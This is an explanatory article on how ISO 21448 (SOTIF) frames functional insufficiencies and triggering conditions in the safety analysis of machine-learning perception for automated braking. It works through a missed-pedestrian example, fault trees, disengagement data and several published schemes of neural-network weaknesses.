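# Deficiencies as combinations of insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the safety analysis of machine-learning perception

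## Why perception without faults can still be unsafe

In the safety analysis of road vehicles, a deficiency is a weakness of a system together with the circumstance that exposes it. Marc Zeller defines it this way in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a 2023 talk for Siemens. Engineers call the weakness an insufficiency and the circumstance a triggering condition, terms that come from ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). They matter a great deal for machine-learning perception, the software that turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of the objects around a vehicle. This software can miss a person on the road although no part of it has failed, so an engineer who looks only for failed parts will not find the cause.

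### A missed pedestrian

A car with automatic emergency braking has a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network that locates the pedestrians in each picture. A planner applies the brakes if it calculates that the car is about to hit one of them. The car is driving towards a low sun when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb. The pedestrian appears in the picture as a dark shape in the glare. The network does not detect the pedestrian, so the planner does not apply the brakes.

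Suppose the manufacturer examines the car afterwards. The camera meets its data sheet, the lens is clean, and the picture is as good as this type of camera can take against the sun. The computer's memory holds exactly the numbers the developers stored. When engineers feed the recorded picture to an identical network on a test bench, it also detects no pedestrian. The brakes respond whenever the planner commands them. Even if the manufacturer replaced every part with a new one of the same type, the car would still not brake.

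The example of the pedestrian in the dark coat is invented, but its layout is ordinary. Zeller's case study is a small rover that measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a YOLO network, and combines their results before it brakes. He lists two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) lists nearly the same two for an emergency-braking function: hitting an obstacle because the car could not brake fully in time, and braking hard for a falsely detected object. The pedestrian example falls under the first hazard.

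### The chain from fault to hazard

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with broken parts and design mistakes. Its standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions used in the 2018 edition. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which is a failure or unintended behaviour of the system with respect to its design intent.

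Developers list the hazards of the vehicle and rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well a driver could avert that harm. The rating determines how much they must do to guard against two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures occur in individual cars, for example when a chip wears out. Systematic failures, such as those from a programming mistake, are latent in every car of the series.

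The vocabulary of cause and effect behind this work is older. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined three terms:

- A failure is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. It is dormant until some input or condition activates it.

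If one memory cell in the braking car's computer is stuck at a wrong value, this fault stays dormant until the program reads the cell. When the network uses the value, a wrong number enters its calculation. This wrong number is the error, and it spreads from step to step until the network fails by omitting from its output a pedestrian who stands in plain view at noon. That failure is an external fault for the planner, where the chain starts again. The planner computes from an incomplete list and sends no command, so the car does not brake. The chain of Avižienis and colleagues ends with the failure, but Zeller's version has a fourth link, the hazard, which connects the failure to a possible accident.

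The missed pedestrian in low sun fits this chain badly, since no memory cell is stuck and all the code meets its specification. The miss can still be called a failure, because Avižienis and colleagues judge correct service by what a system is for. They use the term specification fault when a system conforms to its written description but its users find the result unacceptable. They concede that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may dispute it. On their broad terms, the car contains a fault. This classification is of little help to an engineer, who would still need to know what the description lacks and in which situations that gap causes harm.

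### Fault trees

Engineers draw fault trees to find out which combinations of faults lead to a hazard. A fault tree has an undesired event at the top and branches downwards into causes until it reaches basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Gates join the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

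Take "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" as the top event, with three basic events:

- *A*: the main power supply of the perception computer fails.
- *B*: the backup power supply fails.
- *C*: the brake actuator does not respond.

The computer goes dark only if both supplies fail, so *A* and *B* meet at an AND gate. Either a dark computer or a dead actuator prevents braking, so an OR gate joins that branch to *C*:

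top event = *C* OR (*A* AND *B*)

A cut set is a set of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. The tree has two minimal cut sets, {*C*} and {*A*, *B*}. The set {*A*, *C*} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because *C* alone suffices. A minimal cut set with a single member means that one fault can defeat the whole function, and here that fault is in the actuator.

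Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, and that over some period *A* and *B* each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and *C* has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The pair {*A*, *B*} then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million, and the top event has a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the actuator (*C*), so a third power supply would not be worth the money.

On the November afternoon, the car did not brake, although none of *A*, *B* and *C* occurred. The tree is correct about supplies and actuators, but it does not include the cause of what happened. An analyst could add "the network misses the pedestrian" as a fourth basic event. That would complete the tree on paper but would not explain why the network misses this pedestrian and finds others. Zeller's extended trees, which include deficiencies alongside ordinary failures, are an attempt to fill this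 gap.

### A function that developers specify by examples

A detection network takes in the colour values of a picture and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score for how strongly the picture supports that label. Its output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, developers collect pictures in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. A training program compares the network's boxes with the drawn ones, summarises the differences in a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. After many repetitions, the network reproduces the drawn boxes well on average, and the developers test whether it also does so on new pictures. They then choose a threshold, and only boxes that score above it go to the planner. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer people but brake more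 often for false detections, such as shadows.

Nobody in this process writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Zeller calls this "specification by example" and lists the incomplete specification among the reasons such systems are hard to assure, along with their highly non-linear behaviour and the difficulty of splitting them into blocks that a person can understand. With a conventional program, an engineer can compare a line of code with a requirement and spot the deviation. With the network, a requirement about dark coats in low sun exists only to the extent that the example pictures contain some. If three pictures in a hundred thousand do, missing all three adds almost nothing to the network's average loss. The training program can therefore work correctly and still produce a network with this weakness.

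### What ISO 21448 adds

Experts revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 saw the need for a second standard, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). That standard, ISO 21448, appeared in a preliminary version in 2019 and in its first full edition in June 2022. In the introduction, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) describes systems that can cause hazardous behaviour although they are free of the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Its examples are a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly, one that copes badly with variations in sensor input or surroundings, and a decision algorithm that behaves unexpectedly. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to functions, systems or algorithms that use machine learning. An overview of the causes each standard covers assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms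 to ISO 21448 alone.

In this standard, SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These are, roughly, gaps in the specification and limits of technical performance. The standard applies where safety depends on a correct understanding of the surroundings and that understanding comes from complex sensors and algorithms. It explicitly includes emergency intervention systems, so it covers automatic braking. It does not cover cyberattacks or the faults addressed by ISO 26262.

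ISO 21448 adapts the definition of a hazard from ISO 26262, replacing "malfunctioning" behaviour with "hazardous" behaviour at the level of the vehicle. A car that drives on towards a pedestrian behaves hazardously whether or not anything in it has malfunctioned. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because the remedies differ and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe. Koopman and Widen also find that ISO 26262 counts a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. The boundary between the standards is therefore partly a convention, but a useful one, since checking a car against its design would not reveal a problem with the intended functionality.

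Whether an insufficiency does harm depends on the situation, so ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that connect them. It is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour, and it is known or unknown to the developers. For the braking car, the four areas could look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Dark coat against low sun, after a test drive has revealed the miss | Light coat at noon, where tests show that the car brakes |
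| **Unknown** | Dark coat against low sun, before anyone has tried it | A pedestrian carrying a ladder, whom the network would detect although nobody has tested it |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly, but need statistical tests to show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough. If testing reveals the dark-coat scenario, that scenario moves from the unknown area to the known one, and a better camera or network can then make it harmless. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, since one common scenario with a fatal outcome can pose more risk than a thousand rare and mild ones.

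The unknown hazardous area is the hardest to address because nobody can list the scenarios in it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but provides no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Koopman and Widen question the approach's assumption that developers can make their specifications complete enough before they put the vehicle on the road, given how complex public roads are.

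### Faults and insufficiencies in test drives

California's disengagement reports give some evidence of how often faults and functional insufficiencies cause problems. Companies that test automated cars there must report disengagements, which occur when the automation fails or the test driver has to take control immediately for safety. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), which proposes running several driving systems in parallel, attributes 14% of the disengagements investigated to a fault and 69% to a functional insufficiency.

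The Safety Shell paper takes its figures from *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024). All four contributors to the Safety Shell paper also worked on that study, so the two publications amount to one piece of evidence. Fu and colleagues sorted more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports by cause and found that insufficiencies accounted for five times as many as faults. They counted a disengagement as a fault only where the report clearly claimed one, so the count could miss faults that a company described vaguely. They describe the reports as often ambiguous.

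For that reason they also watched 32 public videos of road tests, a little over ten hours with nine makes of driving system, and compared the street with what the system showed on its display. They found 71 scenarios in which the system's output was wrong, for instance because an object was missing. In 62 of them (87%), a collision or another dangerous situation could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. None of the systems showed any sign of an internal fault at those moments. This supports the pattern in the reports, though public videos are not a random sample and a display may not show every fault.

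Later reports have not made the causes clearer. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023 on average, some of them out of caution, and only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description. Because the descriptions are so limited, the department's categories mostly capture insufficiencies rather than root causes. The California data therefore give good reason to think that insufficiencies stopped these test cars more often than faults did, but much weaker reason to trust the five-to-one ratio.

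## What counts as an insufficiency

ISO divides functional insufficiencies, or insufficiencies for short, into two kinds and defines them in nearly parallel terms:

- An insufficiency of specification is a specification, perhaps an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it.
- A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it.

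Both definitions also cover systems that cannot prevent, or detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by the driver. If someone falls asleep in a car that requires constant supervision and the driver-facing camera does not detect it, the camera has an insufficiency, even though it does not affect the steering. In the example of the missed pedestrian, only hazardous behaviour is relevant, not misuse.

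### Specification or performance, vehicle or element

ISO's example of a gap in the specification is an uncommon road sign. If the specification does not include the sign, the system cannot process it properly, even with a sharper camera. Performance insufficiencies include limited sensor range and limited computing power. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a car that keeps its distance using a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The radar is not broken, and on a straight road it detects a slower car ahead in time. In a bend it detects that car late, so the following car brakes too late and runs into it.

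The missed pedestrian could result from either kind of insufficiency. If the specification did not require the network to detect dark-clothed people in low sun, the specification is insufficient. If it did and the network cannot detect them, the network's performance is insufficient. Engineers need to know which, because without a written requirement they have nothing to test a new network against.

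Insufficiencies also differ in where they sit. The intended functionality, such as braking for pedestrians, belongs to the whole vehicle. An element is a part of the system with its own inputs and outputs, such as a camera, a detection network or a planner. For the braking car, the two distinctions combine like this:

| | Insufficiency of specification | Performance insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle** | The description of the braking function covers pedestrians by day and at night, but not in glare | The complete car recognises pedestrians in glare too late to stop from 60 km/h |
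| **Element** | The requirements for the network give the size and distance of the pedestrians it must find, but do not mention dark clothing | The camera records too little contrast between a dark coat and the road behind it |

When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency at vehicle level, hazardous behaviour follows directly. At element level, the immediate result is an output insufficiency, an inadequate output such as an object list that omits a pedestrian. Whether the car then fails to brake depends on other elements, such as a radar that might still detect an obstacle.

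ISO's scope clause covers three of the four cells in this table, omitting performance insufficiencies at vehicle level. This may be because a car can do no more than its elements allow, though a note on the definition seems to include them. The difference matters little, since engineers have to trace a problem such as a late stop to some element before they can improve anything.

### When a limitation becomes an insufficiency

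ISO counts a limitation as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A camera range limited to 300 metres, for example, endangers nobody in a car that can stop within 50. At the start of a project, developers have a long list of limitations and do not know which ones can contribute to hazardous behaviour. ISO therefore allows them to call a limitation a "potential functional insufficiency" until they have established that it can, and to call a circumstance a "potential triggering condition" while its effect is equally uncertain.

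The definitions look circular. An insufficiency is something that a triggering condition activates, and according to a note in the standard a triggering condition activates an insufficiency. The circle disappears if both terms rest on a single relation. Let *R*(*w*, *c*) mean that weakness *w*, in the presence of condition *c*, contributes to hazardous behaviour. Then:

- *w* is an insufficiency if *R*(*w*, *c*) holds for at least one condition *c*.
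- *c* is a triggering condition if *R*(*w*, *c*) holds for at least one weakness *w*.

"Landlord" and "tenant" are related in the same way. No one can be a landlord without a tenant, or a tenant without a landlord, but anyone who knows what a lease is understands both words.

The relation needs a definition of "hazardous behaviour" that does not mention insufficiencies. ISO does not define the term separately, and its definition of a hazard relies on the same term. But ISO lets developers set physical parameters that determine when behaviour counts as hazardous. For the braking car, they might choose any contact with a pedestrian at more than 5 km/h. The definitions are sound with a threshold of this kind.

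Whether a limitation counts as an insufficiency depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving function is designed to operate. The narrow radar would have no insufficiency in a vehicle that only drives on straight roads. A limitation can also stay "potential" indefinitely, because no number of uneventful test drives proves that it has no trigger. ISO notes that an insufficiency may be unknown at a given point in a system's life, so "potential" describes what the developers know rather than a property of the car.

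A more serious problem is that the insufficiency and the triggering condition can end up with the same content. Suppose an engineer records the insufficiency "does not detect dark-clothed pedestrians in low sun" and the triggering condition "dark-clothed pedestrian in low sun". The entry satisfies the definitions but does not explain the misses. It would if the engineer could describe the weakness independently of the trigger, and if that description predicted other misses, such as dark-clothed cyclists. An independent description is easy to give for the radar, because its field of view is an angle listed on a data sheet.

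### What is weak in a neural network

A detection network has no such data sheet. Its abilities depend on millions of weights, and no single weight represents dark coats. Researchers mostly describe its weaknesses in one of four ways.

The most obvious insufficiency is a gap in the training data. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that training approximates an unknown distribution of pictures and objects from a limited sample. The network makes mistakes wherever this approximation is too poor. If a hundred thousand training pictures contain only three dark coats, the approximation may well be poor for dark coats. However, a gap does not guarantee a miss, because networks often handle pictures unlike any in their training data.

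A network can also learn a shortcut. Willers and colleagues point out that networks learn correlations between pixels and boxes, not causal or semantic relationships. If most people in the training pictures stand on zebra crossings, the stripes may raise a person's score, so someone who steps off the kerb elsewhere will get a lower one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a network labelled a monkey as a person once the picture also contained a guitar.

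A network is poorly calibrated if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the example that about 80% of the detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Willers and colleagues report that common networks tend to be overconfident, and that many can output extremely high probabilities for inputs far from their training data. In the braking car, the problem could be too little confidence. Suppose the network scores the dark shape at 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, but 70% of such shapes in low sun are pedestrians. The network has then picked up some evidence of a person, but the threshold discards it.

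Brittleness means that a small change in the picture greatly changes the output, even though the picture still shows the same thing. Sensor noise, a change in the light, or a pattern designed by an attacker can have this effect. Brittleness also appears in video when a network detects a pedestrian in one frame and loses the same pedestrian in the next.

These descriptions do not all refer to the same kind of thing. The training images stay with the developers, so a gap in them can affect the car only through the resulting weights. Burton accordingly treats limitations in the training data as a cause of insufficiencies. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* instead describes the result of a training set that lacks an animal class as a specification insufficiency. That reading fits Zeller's phrase "specification by example". The boundary between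 specification and performance is fairly clear for a radar, but for a network it depends on whether one regards the training data as part of the specification.

### Four schemes of sources and weaknesses

Willers and colleagues at Bosch list nine underlying issues, which they call safety concerns. Each is either the direct cause of an insufficiency or a black-box characteristic that makes safety hard to assess. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) starts instead from the weaknesses, which it lists as a lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. It traces these to inherited and acquired reasons. Inherited reasons lie in the principles of current AI, and developers have to accept them. Acquired reasons, such as an unbalanced data set, arise during development.

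Burton adapts the dependability chain of Avižienis and colleagues, with insufficiencies in the place of faults. A cause such as unsuitable training data leads to an insufficiency in the model, and certain inputs then expose it and produce an error. The error becomes a failure only if later processing does not compensate for it. A program that follows objects over time could, for example, bridge a single missed frame. Abrecht and colleagues revised the Bosch list in 2023 and 2024 and aligned it closely with ISO 21448. The schemes describe similar steps in different words:

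| | Source | Weakness | Wrong output | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sämann and colleagues | inherited or acquired reason | insufficiency | error | failure |
| Willers and colleagues | safety concern | functional insufficiency | error | hazardous behaviour |
| Burton | cause | insufficiency | model error | failure |
| Abrecht and colleagues | safety concern | functional insufficiency | output insufficiency | hazardous behaviour |

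The revised Bosch list has fourteen concerns in four categories:

- Open-world context: nobody can specify the ODD in full, the data cover too little of it, and the world changes over time.
- Data: the same material leaks into training and test sets, labels are poor, the data are biased, or they come from a different setting or camera.
- Characteristics of the network: design choices in training have side effects, confidence is unreliable, and the network is brittle and incomprehensible.
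- Analysis and evaluation: what developers intend, specify and build diverges, the metrics ignore safety, and predictions for rare cases remain unknown.

Abrecht and colleagues prefer to work from the sources of errors because the same wrong output can have different causes. A network may miss a stop sign because its training data included no similar sign, or because someone put a sticker on the sign to fool the network. Training on more pictures of signs might solve the first problem but not the second.

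The schemes disagree about where particular weaknesses belong. Abrecht and colleagues classify brittleness as a source, while Sämann and colleagues classify a lack of robustness as a weakness. Burton also classifies it as a weakness, but the cause Burton gives, the way networks react to minor changes in their input, nearly restates the weakness. The schemes also classify the dark coat in low sun differently. Sämann and colleagues list unusual lighting and clothing under generalisation, while Burton treats lighting under robustness and Abrecht and colleagues mention it under brittleness.

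Some entries are not insufficiencies in ISO's sense. No condition on the road activates a lack of explainability, and a network that nobody understands may still detect every pedestrian. Burton more plausibly calls it an exacerbating factor, because it makes other weaknesses harder to find. Leakage between training and test data is similar, because it inflates test results and may let a weak network pass. A lack of efficiency fits ISO's definition better, since detecting something too late can be as dangerous as not detecting it.

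In the worked examples of Abrecht and colleagues, the insufficiency is the vaguest part of the causal chain. When a network fails on an unfamiliar stop sign, they name the sign as the triggering condition, the lack of similar signs in training as the concern, and the failure to recognise it as the output insufficiency. They identify only a broad failure to generalise between the concern and the output. All four schemes rest on expert judgement, and two come from overlapping teams at one company. They are useful checklists, but they can't be assumed to be complete.

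### AI errors in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO has since published its own scheme in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). The document defines terms for root causes, errors and failures. Its section on causal models covers a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. Burton had recommended in 2022, while the document was in preparation, that it refer to a causal model.

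In the document's scope, ISO lists three origins of undesired behaviour in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. "Output insufficiency" comes from ISO 21448, while the other two terms resemble the systematic and random hardware failures of ISO 26262. The document therefore covers the kinds of safety addressed by both standards for the AI parts of a vehicle. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the longer lists of safety concerns remain useful alongside it.

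*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises how developers should carry out a safety analysis under ISO/PAS 8800. They should find the faults and AI errors that could violate safety requirements, analyse their causes and develop countermeasures. They should also look for "dataset insufficiencies". This use of "insufficiency" is broader than that in ISO 21448, which applies the term only to the system and its elements.

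Abbaspour and colleagues also show that a component can have an insufficiency even if it receives the lowest rating in a functional safety analysis. In their constructed example, a car allows hands-off driving only on motorways, but its perception system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway. Under ISO 26262, the unintended activation requires no special safety measures because the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. Under ISO 21448, it is still a hazard because the car may leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

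### A network that meets its error rate

Suppose the developers allow the network to miss at most 1% of pedestrians. They test it on pictures of 10,000 pedestrians, and it passes, missing 80 of them, or 0.8%. Those 80 include all 20 pedestrians in dark coats against low sun, so the network will also miss the pedestrian in the braking example.

It nevertheless has a performance insufficiency. ISO's definition makes no exception for elements that meet their requirements, and the inability to detect these 20 people can contribute to a collision. Whether the risk is acceptable is a separate question, because SOTIF requires only the absence of unreasonable risk. If dark coats and low sun coincide rarely enough, the manufacturer may be able to argue that the remaining risk is tolerable.

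The requirement is also at fault. Burton expresses an acceptance criterion roughly as follows:

P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

The assumptions describe when the network has to work, for example whenever a pedestrian is within 40 metres. The guarantee describes what it must then deliver, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability of success. This single number does not show how the misses cluster. Suppose the car can brake in time if the network detects the pedestrian in at least one of ten consecutive pictures. If the network misses 1% of pictures independently, the probability of ten misses in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. If it instead misses one pedestrian in a hundred in all ten pictures and never misses the others, the average miss rate is still 1%, but the car fails to brake in time for one pedestrian in a hundred.

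A specification that contains only an average error rate is insufficient if it lets through a network that always misses the same people. Burton therefore suggests additional requirements, such as a maximum number of successive errors or an equal distribution of errors across kinds of input. The average can mislead in either direction. Willers and colleagues note that a pedestrian 500 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h counts as much as one directly in front of it, which makes the network look worse than it is. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a test set full of large, unobstructed objects can hide the difficult cases. The measured rate also depends partly on how many low-sun pictures the testers happened to include, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road.

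The case becomes much harder if the misses have no pattern. A network might miss one ordinary pedestrian in clear daylight but find the same person when the picture shifts by a single pixel. Because the network always gives the same output for the same picture, that exact arrangement of pixels is a trigger, and on a literal reading ISO's definition still applies. But the engineer can describe the weakness only by saying that the network is wrong in a small share of cases. Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks with the same overall performance can have completely different insufficiencies. When misses have no pattern, the error rate describes the problem better than any named insufficiency, and separating the weakness from the trigger offers little guidance on what to change.

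### An object that nobody specified

Electric scooters, which Abrecht and colleagues use as an example of an unforeseen road user, arrived on the roads after developers had compiled many of their detection data sets. A network with a fixed set of labels cannot output "electric scooter" if the set lacks that label. It either assigns another label or reports nothing, and it computes its scores as if the known labels covered everything.

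This looks like an insufficiency of specification, by analogy with ISO's uncommon road sign, but whether it is one depends on how the car responds. Abrecht and colleagues expect that a network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, so the car would still brake. If that always worked, the missing label would be harmless and remain at most a potential insufficiency. It could become a real one if the planner predicted that the "pedestrian" would move at walking pace and the car braked too late for a rider at 20 km/h.

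ISO's definition does not involve blame, so the old specification can be called insufficient even though it described the roads of its time correctly. An insufficiency can be unknown, and a specification that was once good enough can become insufficient when the world outside the car changes, even if no one has altered the car's code.

The wording of the requirement can change the kind of insufficiency. Suppose the detector misses a scooter. If the specification lists only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, the specification is insufficient because it omits scooters. If it requires braking for any solid object in the car's path, the miss is a performance insufficiency of the detector. The broader wording covers more unexpected objects, but it is harder to turn into training images and tests, because someone still has to decide whether the car should brake for a cardboard box or a drifting plastic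 bag.

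## What counts as a triggering condition

ISO defines a triggering condition, or trigger, as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with foreseeable misuse. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign on a motorway as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the error is the trigger, and the low accuracy of the system's perception is the insufficiency.

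Most, but not all, triggering conditions lie outside the car. According to ISO, a scene can include the tyre pressure and failures of parts of the system. If a headlamp fails at dusk, a pedestrian may be too dark for the network to detect. The broken headlamp falls under ISO 26262, but the poor light can still activate an insufficiency of the network.

The preliminary edition of the standard used "event" rather than "condition", as in the clause heading "Identification and Evaluation of triggering events" (ISO, 2019). Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, give poor weather and poor-quality reflections as possible causes of such events. "Event" suits weather badly, because in the 2022 edition an event is an occurrence at a point in time, such as a tree falling onto the street 50 metres ahead. "Condition"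 covers both events, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and things that last, such as a dark coat or a sun that can stay low for an hour. CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a glossary for automated mobility, still lists "initiating event" and "activating event" as synonyms.

### Several conditions at once

Suppose the developers of the braking car test the network with a pedestrian in four situations:

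| | Light coat | Dark coat |
|---|---|---|
| **High sun** | detected | detected |
| **Low sun ahead of the car** | detected | missed |

Neither the coat nor the sun is enough to cause a miss. The trigger is a conjunction:

pedestrian in the car's path AND dark coat AND low sun ahead

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe a trigger as a combination of scenario conditions. For a false negative (a present object that the detector does not report), they include the missed object itself, along with conditions such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. A missed pedestrian, for example, is part of the trigger because the false negative could not occur without a pedestrian on the road.

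A useful trigger is like a minimal cut set. If the analyst removes any part, the remainder no longer causes the miss. On the afternoon of the missed pedestrian, there may also have been wet leaves on the road and a red van at the kerb. A trigger that includes all of these details describes only that incident, so the analyst will not recognise the next one. "Low sun" alone is too broad, because the car usually brakes correctly in low sun.

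The conditions can also build up gradually, which ISO allows for in a note. As the sun sinks, the network's score for the pedestrian might fall from 0.7 to 0.6 and then to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5. With a slightly lighter coat, the score would not cross the threshold until the sun was lower. "Dark coat and low sun" is therefore a rough label for a range of combinations of coat brightness and sun height, and testers need specific values for both before they can stage such a scenario.

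### Sorting the conditions of a scenario

A street scene contains far more conditions than an analyst can examine. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort them with two questions:

- Does the condition affect the system's input, such as sensor data, messages from other vehicles or stored maps?
- Does it influence whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm?

They apply the questions to a car that has a camera and fails to brake. The presence of an obstacle matters in both respects, because it changes the picture and gives the car something to hit. The obstacle's colour changes only the picture. Road friction does not affect the picture, but it does influence whether the lack of braking ends in a collision. For the missed pedestrian, the sorting looks like this:

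| | Influences whether harm results | Does not influence it |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the camera picture** | Pedestrian in the car's path | Colour of the coat |
| **Does not affect the picture** | Road friction | Music on the car radio |

This sorting lets analysts start with a simple model and refine it. To judge how severe a failure to brake would be, they include the pedestrian and the friction but not the coat. They add the coat when they look for the cause of the failure, and they leave the radio out at both stages.

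In this scheme, every triggering condition affects the input, but most things that affect the input, such as the clouds and the pattern of the paving, make no difference to whether the network detects the pedestrian. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that an obstacle's colour may or may not be responsible for a particular miss. An engineer can test this by changing only the colour. If the network detects the pedestrian in a light coat, the dark coat was part of the trigger; otherwise, the colour was irrelevant. This test is easy in a simulator but hard on the road, where the light never repeats exactly, so engineers also look for triggers in a network's recorded errors.

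Some conditions fit more than one cell. Low sun affects the picture, as the colour of the coat does. It does not make an impact any harder, but it can dazzle a driver who would otherwise have braked in time, and so influence whether harm results. Rain makes the road slippery and also changes the picture by making the road shine. Sorting these effects separately is clearer than forcing "rain" into one cell.

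The rule that triggers must affect the input is disputable. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* lists a road made slippery by heavy rain as a triggering condition for a robot vehicle that brakes for obstacles. The robot starts braking when the distance to an obstacle falls below

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here *v* is the robot's speed, ρ its response time, *a* its maximum acceleration during that time and *b* its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 1 second, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 5 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. If the wet road halves the deceleration, the robot needs about 52 metres to stop even if it does not accelerate, so it hits an obstacle that its sensors detected in time.

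ISO's definitions support calling the slippery road a trigger, because they include limited actuation among the performance insufficiencies and do not require a trigger to pass through a sensor. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's rule is therefore too narrow for the whole vehicle, but it holds for a detection network, whose output depends only on the image.

### Conditions outside the design domain

ISO holds that situations outside the ODD may need analysis even when a function is designed to work only within it. For example, a driver might activate a motorway function in a town, where the car then ignores a stop sign. This misuse can itself be a triggering condition, even if the car has a positioning system that should prevent the activation.

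A car can also leave its ODD without any misuse. If the manufacturer excludes low sun from the braking function's ODD, the driver can still turn a corner and face the sun with the function on. The combination of pedestrian, coat and sun then causes the same miss as before. The exclusion leaves the trigger in place and adds the task of detecting that the car has left the ODD and responding in time. According to ISO, leaving the ODD can lead to hazardous behaviour and require a response from the driver.

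### Misuse by the driver

ISO distinguishes direct from indirect misuse by causal role. Direct misuse, such as activating the motorway function in a town, can cause the hazardous behaviour. When it does, it is a trigger, or part of one if other conditions are also needed. Indirect misuse makes the hazardous behaviour harder to control, as when a driver falls asleep while supervising the car, or makes its consequences worse, as when a passenger unbuckles the seat belt. Neither makes the car steer or brake wrongly, so neither counts as a trigger.

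Indirect misuse can still involve a trigger of its own. In ISO's example of a motorway function with a driver-facing camera, harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive while one condition makes the car choose a wrong path and another stops the camera from detecting the inattention. Those two conditions are triggering conditions for different insufficiencies. The second might be a pair of sunglasses that hides the driver's eyes.

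### An attack as a trigger

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a network err. Abrecht and colleagues describe a car that does not stop at an intersection because such a patch makes its network miss the stop sign, and they call the patch a triggering condition. The patch fits ISO's definition because it is a condition of the scenario and the definition does not mention intent. But ISO 21448 does not cover cyberattacks. Its overview of standards assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434.

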